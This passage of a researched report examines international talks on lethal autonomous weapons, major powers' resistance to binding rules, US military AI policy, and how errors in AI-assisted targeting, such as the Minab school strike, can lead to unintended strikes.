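The ICRC also argues for acting early, before armies depend on the weapons. Its preferred precedent is the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before such lasers were widely used. The comparison is weaker than it was a decade ago, because the ICRC itself now says autonomous weapons are "already a reality".

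### The talks in Geneva

The parties to the CCW, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally in each of the next three years, and at the end of 2016 a review conference set up a formal group of governmental experts. The next review conference took place in 2021. The ICRC (2021) called its decisions on autonomous weapons a missed opportunity, but was confident that states would find a path towards a binding instrument in 2022.

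In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase allowed opponents of a treaty to take part without conceding that there would be one.

Consensus means that any of the 128 parties can block a decision. In a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The rule also affects the wording of texts long before anyone uses a veto, as the group's last week showed.

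On 3 September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had deleted a paragraph from the draft. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Brazil regretted the deletion and warned that any further dilution would be "untenable".

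The next day the group adopted a weaker text, and Brazil joined the consensus. The text no longer mentioned the weapons' reliability and predictability, or required that people be able to trace how they were used. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute.

The adopted report includes things the group had failed to agree on for years: a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict, and measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. But it omits both bans at the centre of the proposal. According to the ICRC, the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text. Stop Killer Robots had already pointed out in August that the group was not discussing a ban on weapons aimed at people. Supporters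 hoped to restore both bans in treaty negotiations, where the same consensus rule would apply.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the Seventh Review Conference to open formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, drawing on NPR and the German agency DPA, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand.

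The main dispute was over the word "negotiate". Some delegations objected to it, and the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreed word was "elaborate" in the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group has until 2028 to produce an instrument. It will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW.

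Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted another missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The result lies between the positions states took in September. Brazil and Ireland had ruled out a simple extension of the talks, and they got more than that, since the group must now draft an instrument, not just a list of elements. However, after thirteen years governments still have not agreed that the instrument should be binding.

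The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines instead, through a five-year process. In September, it had said that the group needed several more years, more sessions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because humanitarian law already applies in full. Israel was less explicit in September, stressing that the group's report left open what kind of outcome might follow. All three want the discussion to stay in the CCW, where each of them can block a treaty. China did not commit itself either way and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

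### Majorities without a treaty

Supporters of a treaty win easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Austria introduced the 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), on behalf of a group that included Brazil and Mexico. Austria told delegates that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained its priority. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution urged the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

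The committee approved a stronger resolution in October 2026. The ICRC says that 163 states backed the resolution's call "to negotiate an instrument". That wording does not require the instrument to be binding, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige states to do anything.

Support falls as the commitment becomes more definite. The resolution had the support of 163 states, while 130 have told the campaigners' researchers that they want a binding treaty. In Geneva, about 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and by August only 66 of the CCW's parties had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. The figures are not strictly comparable, because about 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW, but the voluntary texts on military AI also lost signatures as they became more concrete.

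Supporters have a way around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. A majority is 65 states, one fewer than the 66 in the campaign's count. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, a risk that In den Bosch raised in March. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the CCW, because splitting the work among several forums could deepen divisions. Singapore warned against a premature treaty, saying that one without the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons could hardly be effective.

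### What a weapons treaty would leave out

Advocates of a treaty also cite the danger of unintended war. Guterres and Spoljaric warned in 2023 that autonomous weapons may make starting a conflict seem less risky and so lead to inadvertent escalation, and the 2025 resolution mentioned miscalculation. Some of the proposed rules would help, because a weapon that operates in a small area for a short time, supervised by someone who can switch it off, is less likely to attack the wrong country's forces.

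But the ICRC designed the proposal mainly to protect people from the effects of war. Radars and warships are among the targets it regards as most suitable for autonomous weapons, because they are military by nature and often far from civilians. They are also the targets on which a mistaken strike could most easily start a confrontation between states. A missile could sink the wrong frigate on the open sea and still comply with every limit on civilian presence and type of target.

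The larger gap concerns AI that does not fire weapons. The ICRC's legal paper explicitly excludes decision-support systems, and the CCW talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons. If an officer approves each strike that a program recommends, even after only a few seconds' thought, the weapon is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, and most of the proposed rules would not apply. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo is even further from the treaty's subject.

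Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that systems that advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and so may fall outside strict definitions of autonomous weapons. They propose closer oversight of any system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human makes the final decision. This would cover targeting software, but probably not a chatbot that summarises cargo manifests unless someone used the summaries to plan an attack.

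The UN deals with these wider uses separately and more loosely. The General Assembly resolution of December 2025 that led to the Geneva exchange on military AI provided only for informal discussion. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* also records a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three have promised to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. The resolution framed human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, which may explain some of the votes against it.

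## Why major military powers resist new international rules

Most of the governments that opposed binding rules in November 2026 had done so for years. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that the opponents in December 2021 already included the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all argued for a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which draws on The Guardian.

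Several of these governments still support non-binding rules. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The United States also used to combine opposition to binding rules with support for non-binding ones, but it no longer does.

### The American change of course

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It updated the directive in January 2023, a month before Washington launched the Political Declaration (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against the resolution that led to the Geneva exchange. Its delegation said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms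 Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He described military AI as a race and told his commanders to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how far a system does what its makers and users intend. If he meant it in that sense, he was accepting that some systems in service would act in unintended ways.

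The rest of the memo puts this preference into practice. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a company's models, a condition that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

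Under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", Hegseth's memo also redefines "Responsible AI" as models without ideological "tuning" or vendor restrictions on lawful military use. In the Political Declaration, responsible use had meant testing, training, senior review and the ability to switch a system off.

There is a serious case for approving military software faster. If the Pentagon takes a year to approve software, its staff must use AI models that are much worse than those available to the public and make more mistakes. Speed can also decide battles. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, Annett writes for the US National Defense University that the emphasis on faster decisions tends to make multinational norms a lower priority.

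*The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, argues that the memo measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but none of the metrics he listed counts errors. Thirty days is enough to install a model, but not to learn how it fails across all the jobs three million people might give it.

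The US Navy's strategy repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

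### Which American rules still stand

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban any type of weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of a new weapon in cases of urgent military need. The directive appears to be still in force, but a new version is overdue.

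On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could put American and allied troops at risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The Pentagon was still relying on the existing directive when it answered reporters' questions that month, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

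The deadline passed in early September. The new version was still unreleased at the end of that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. No replacement seems to have appeared since. Meanwhile, Hegseth ordered his staff to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

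Congress may yet put limits into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But Congress had still not passed the annual defence bill, which usually includes such rules, by mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's prospects as uncertain.

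The status of the Pentagon's responsible-AI rules is less clear. Since 2020 it has had five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth did not repeal them, but he told his chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, without specifying what to remove. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to follow the principles, so they keep some force there while that requirement stands. It does not cover other uses, such as a chatbot that summarises cargo manifests.

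Trump's June memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance. That guidance had listed forbidden uses, including removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. The replacement has no such list, but it requires systems to be reliable and controllable, orders testing and staff training, and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. Agencies have to work out the methods themselves.

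The administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the Political Declaration, but it shows little sign of still promoting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the Declaration's training and support for other countries as work "previously done", and suggests that the REAIM summits take over that work. American forces still have orders to test their systems and train their people, as the Declaration recommends. But the administration has largely stopped asking other states to accept a common standard, and at home a board can now waive many of the safeguards that slow adoption.

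### Russia: the law is already sufficient

Russia has opposed new rules more consistently than any other major power. In a 2019 working paper for the expert group in Geneva, it argued that autonomous weapons could strike military targets more accurately than human operators, whose fatigue and emotions cause errors. It concluded that states should apply existing humanitarian law faithfully instead of adding to it. Its delegates made the same case in November 2026 and accused the European Union of politicising the talks, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*.

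On the last night, the draft mandate still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 in the morning both were gone, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian were less critical of the US delegation, which they thought was looking for wording that everyone could accept. IANS reports that in September the two countries forced the removal from the draft of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

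One serious argument against new rules is that existing law is sufficient. Humanitarian law regulates attacks according to the target, the expected harm and the commander's care, whatever the weapon. It applied to aircraft and guided missiles without a separate treaty for each. A special rule for autonomous weapons could also place stricter limits on a careful commander who uses a reliable machine than on a careless one who uses old artillery.

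But the new American targeting doctrine inadvertently supports the ICRC's reply that general rules leave too much open to interpretation. It says that reliance on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. Those guidelines could be national, so the passage is not in itself an argument for a treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the law already answers the difficult questions.

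Russia's conduct politically weakens its case against new rules. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, accuses the Kremlin of relentlessly violating international rules. But if the problem is that states break existing laws, they could break a new treaty too.

### Israel: judgement instead of control

Israel has said less in public than the others. Its delegates have said at the Geneva talks that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that such weapons may help armies comply with it. Israel attended the first REAIM summit in 2023 but did not endorse the Call to Action.

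Israel prefers the term "human judgement", which the American directive also uses, while campaigners demand "meaningful human control". An officer can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target, and then leave the rest to the machine. Control, as most campaigners understand it, requires somebody who can still intervene after launch. Israel's wording would therefore allow weapons that keep working after an enemy has jammed their radio link. Campaigners reply that circumstances may change after the officer's decision, and that a person needs to be able to stop the attack when they do.

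### China: who writes the rules

China's objections are different. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW, and much of the paper was consistent with support for new rules. China urged states, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It warned of miscalculation and escalation, and called for humans to be able to suspend weapon systems at any time.

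The paper also called for an international mechanism open to all countries, and opposed ideological dividing lines, an overstretched idea of national security and artificial barriers to technology. The concern is that countries with an early lead in AI will write standards that suit them, and then use those standards to keep others behind. American export controls on advanced chips, which began in 2022, must have strengthened this concern. It is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against rules drafted in Washington than against a treaty negotiated at the UN, where China has a seat and, in the CCW, a veto.

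China's record at the REAIM summits partly fits this explanation. It endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but neither of the later texts. After the Seoul summit, its foreign ministry pointed to President Xi Jinping's initiative on AI governance and said that China remained open to working with others. China may have declined to endorse the later texts because they were more specific than the first and came from a process that American allies led. The Seoul text's coverage of human control over nuclear weapons is a less likely reason, because Xi and Biden agreed on that principle two months later and China also declined to endorse the A Coruña document, which left nuclear weapons out.

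China has also seemed more willing than Russia to accept a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine, The Guardian listed China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol.

China has listed five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, have no human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and can learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a drone that can be stopped after launch is exempt. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so China could support such a ban and give up almost nothing.

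### Early limits and rivals who cheat

Opponents also argue that limits adopted now would freeze a technology nobody yet understands. The terms are still in dispute. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and the term "agentic warfare" is now in use as well. The Pentagon plans to review its directive every year, but a treaty that 128 states must amend by consensus could not keep up, and armies might be stuck with a badly chosen limit for decades.

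The history of the American directive suggests that this danger is manageable. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the directive's definition depends on what people do, not on what a machine is made of. The Pentagon has kept essentially the same test since 2012, when the AI in weapons was far simpler. Rules about what a person must be able to do, such as stop an attack, probably become outdated more slowly than rules about hardware or software. But CSIS wants the definition updated, because people still apply it to the drone and overlook the software that directs the drone.

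Distrust of rivals is harder to answer. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to avoid enforcement of its obligations. If China treated AI rules the same way, they would mainly restrict the United States. In his June memorandum, Trump makes the related complaint that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

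Trade is an imperfect guide to weapons, however, because a government that secretly subsidises its exporters profits from doing so, while one that secretly fields an unpredictable drone may lose its own soldiers to it. Fear of cheating is therefore a good reason to keep weapons that work well, including drones that reliably attack people, but a poor reason to refuse to test systems or agree to call a rival after an accident. Chinese officials can also doubt Washington's commitment, since it wrote a declaration on responsible use in 2023 but declined to endorse a similar text three years later.

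Some people who want faster adoption think it is compatible with safeguards. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a committee of Britain's House of Lords accepted that AI could make British forces more effective, but wanted human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. It also warned the government that it needed public confidence to use such weapons at all. Its advice was mainly about what Britain should do regardless of its rivals, so it is harder to dismiss on the ground that others would cheat.

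### Does better targeting spare civilians?

Trump's June memorandum includes the most attractive argument against new limits, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The argument has some merit, because people make many of the mistakes that kill civilians. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list on board. Software that checked the aim point against it might have stopped the attack.

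*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the American research organisation CNA, identified mistaken identity and the failure to notice nearby civilians as recurring causes of harm, and proposed AI tools to warn crews of both. Such tools give commanders reasons to hold fire, but most of the Pentagon's new projects are meant to help them act faster. In his January memo, Hegseth promised to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years" and did not mention any civilians other than his staff. However, the revised targeting doctrine does include new material on reducing civilian harm.

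Speed matters because total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm each one does. If AI halves the average number of civilians killed per strike, but an army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. The army could reply that it will win sooner, or that it would otherwise have used cruder weapons. Either may be true in a particular war, but better targeting alone does not make either true.

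Recent wars do not settle whether AI-supported targeting reduces casualties. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that Israel and the United States have used it in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with a huge number of casualties, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day. The toll does not show how many people the two armies would have killed without these systems. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. Bloomberg's account does not say whether AI played any part in choosing the target, so critics cannot simply count the strike against AI.

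Testing whether AI support makes strikes safer for civilians would mean comparing similar strikes with and without it, using independent investigators' counts of civilian deaths. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison. Governments that claim this benefit have the strike records needed for at least a first comparison, so the burden of proof is on them. Even good results would mainly weaken the case for the proposed ban on weapons that target people. They would not justify weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, and the treaty proposals would not restrict software like the Kunduz alarm.

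## How AI errors lead to unintended strikes and confrontations

People disagree about new rules partly because they disagree about how real the danger is. Software often makes errors, but most do no harm because somebody notices them or because nothing important depends on the output. An error leads to an unintended strike or a confrontation between states only when the people and procedures around the software fail to stop it. Five mechanisms make that failure more likely: false outputs look authoritative, forces act quickly on old or wrong data, systems operate in conditions their testers never tried, people have less time to decide, and opposing systems react to each other.

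### False outputs that look authoritative

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, composes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, which doesn't guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. An unsure human analyst tends to hedge or ask a colleague, but a chatbot may state a guess as firmly as a fact. Each time someone copies the claim into a briefing, it gets further removed from the conversation that produced it. In the case of the Chinese ship, one reformatting was enough to separate the claim from its source.

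Software that merges information can have a similar effect without inventing anything. The main example in US forces is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. The software then proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munition. After the strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. From late 2024, it also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

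US forces relied on Maven to identify their most important targets in the war with Iran. They hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare cites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israeli forces were also using Maven.

Combining eight or nine systems on one screen saves commanders a great deal of time, but it can hide differences in data quality. A minute-old radar contact and a ten-year-old database entry may look equally reliable on the map unless the software marks the difference and someone pays attention to it.

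### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and blamed an accumulation of small failures. Bloomberg's article appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

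Death tolls differ. The conflict research group Airwars spent months verifying identities and named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, cites Iranian officials for a lower figure of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them schoolchildren. Since 168 is also the top of Airwars' range for all the dead, someone may have reported a total as a count of children, though no source confirms this. Airwars' figures are the most reliable because the group publishes the names, which others can check.

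Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Three years later, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The error arose because the American target record still described the building as a naval facility of the Guards.

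That record was in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that often depends on staff to enter information by hand. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg article, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found the database unable to meet current needs. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The military's revised targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists.

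An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, and the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the entry. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, later asked Hegseth what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such doubts and why the school had stayed on the list for years (Kaine, 2026).

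Outdated target records were a known problem. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and when relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update its critical targets. They did not finish their updates before the war with Iran. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that analysts had updated the data on mobile and more threatening sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. Much of the information behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

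The software staff use to develop targets did flag this, through built-in alerts for records that needed rechecking, but three people told CNN that senior commanders had set the alerts aside. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The pace of planning removed most of the remaining chances to catch the mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. Staff in earlier conflicts had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one of ten people at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such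 reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

Commanders could also have ordered an optional vetting of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable." Central Command did review its targets, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether the review included this vetting.

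A UN fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly in September 2026, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. It ruled out an accidental hit during an attack on the base next door and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school itself. The mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

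According to Reuters, the UN also found that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which fits the American account less well. A wrong entry for a fixed facility and a bad tip about one man's whereabouts are different mistakes, though planners could have made both. In May, a US commander called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The UN mission found no evidence that anybody had used the school for military purposes.

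The missiles went where the planners had sent them, so the strike was a miscalculation, although press reports often call it accidental. It did not start a confrontation, because the war had already begun that day. The error in the ship case harmed nobody but nearly started a confrontation.

### Did AI contribute to the strike?

According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". But six months later, Bloomberg's sources said that the mislabelled site had gone into Maven with the other candidates and come out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command relied on the software too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that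 there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These statements can all be true. The false entry for a naval facility was years old, and nobody has suggested that AI created it. A planner working from a printed list could have sent missiles to the same address. But Maven may have made the error less likely to be caught, because staff who think the system is checking have less reason to check for themselves. A printed list is safer in that respect because it doesn't give them that impression.

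According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir responded to the strike by adding functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed, and these have already caught some anomalies. So Maven probably could not do this before the strike, though some of its users thought it did. The change also supports the case for more AI in targeting, because a program that compared each target with public maps, as some experts propose, might have flagged the school.

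Without Maven, the planners would have had the same wrong record and the same commanders willing to override alerts, but perhaps a shorter list for the first day and more time for each target. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that AI was a contributing cause, through speed and misplaced trust. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has confirmed that the school was among them. The account of overreliance comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation.

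The White House said in March that the Pentagon would release a full report on the Iran school strike, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April. In July, Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. By October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A week after the vote, the United States had not directly accepted responsibility, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* The report appears not to have been published by early December. Both the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill contain provisions to force its release.

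The delay may also have led to deaths. CNN's sources said that Central Command had shared what it learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the usual last stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage.

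### Conditions unlike those in testing

Test results apply in the field only if conditions there resemble the test cases. Defense One reported in 2021 on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles in images, which had seemed to perform well. When the Air Force tried it on images from a different angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. The score was useless as a warning because it depended on the same unsuitable training data as the answers.

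Enemies also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent days training a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged the Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the ground and two hid under a cardboard box, and the detector missed all four.

The best-documented deaths from this mechanism involve older automation rather than modern AI. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects by how they fly. During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the computer mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on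 radars. The criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

The battery received no reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, and its own communications gear had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the ministry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

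On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had performed well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which crews would need to rely mostly on the computer. In Iraq, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile the Patriot engaged. The board wanted operators to be more involved.

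### Less time to decide

AI shortens the time commanders take to decide, because it gives them options sooner and lets the enemy act sooner, which makes waiting more dangerous. Checking targets does not speed up as much, because somebody still has to get a new satellite image, look at it and perhaps call an analyst. If a careful check takes two hours, a list of 1,000 targets needs 2,000 hours of work, however quickly the software produced the list. Commanders who want to strike the next day must then find more staff, automate the checks or skip them.

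In a crisis the shortage of time is worse, because the question may be whether an attack is already on its way. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of the checks when there is no attack. The alarm sounds. Most people would conclude that an attack is almost certain, but the answer depends on how common attacks were to begin with. The probability that an alarm is real is

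*p* × 0.999 ÷ [*p* × 0.999 + (1 − *p*) × 0.001]

where *p* is the share of checks in which an attack is really under way. The table works this out for two values of *p*.

| | Attack in 1 check in 100,000 | Attack in 1 check in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks under way | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real alarms | 999 | 999 |
| False alarms | 99,999 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1% | About 91% |

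Both columns describe the same system. When attacks are rare, its false alarms far outnumber its real detections, because even a low error rate produces many errors over a huge number of checks made when no attack is under way.

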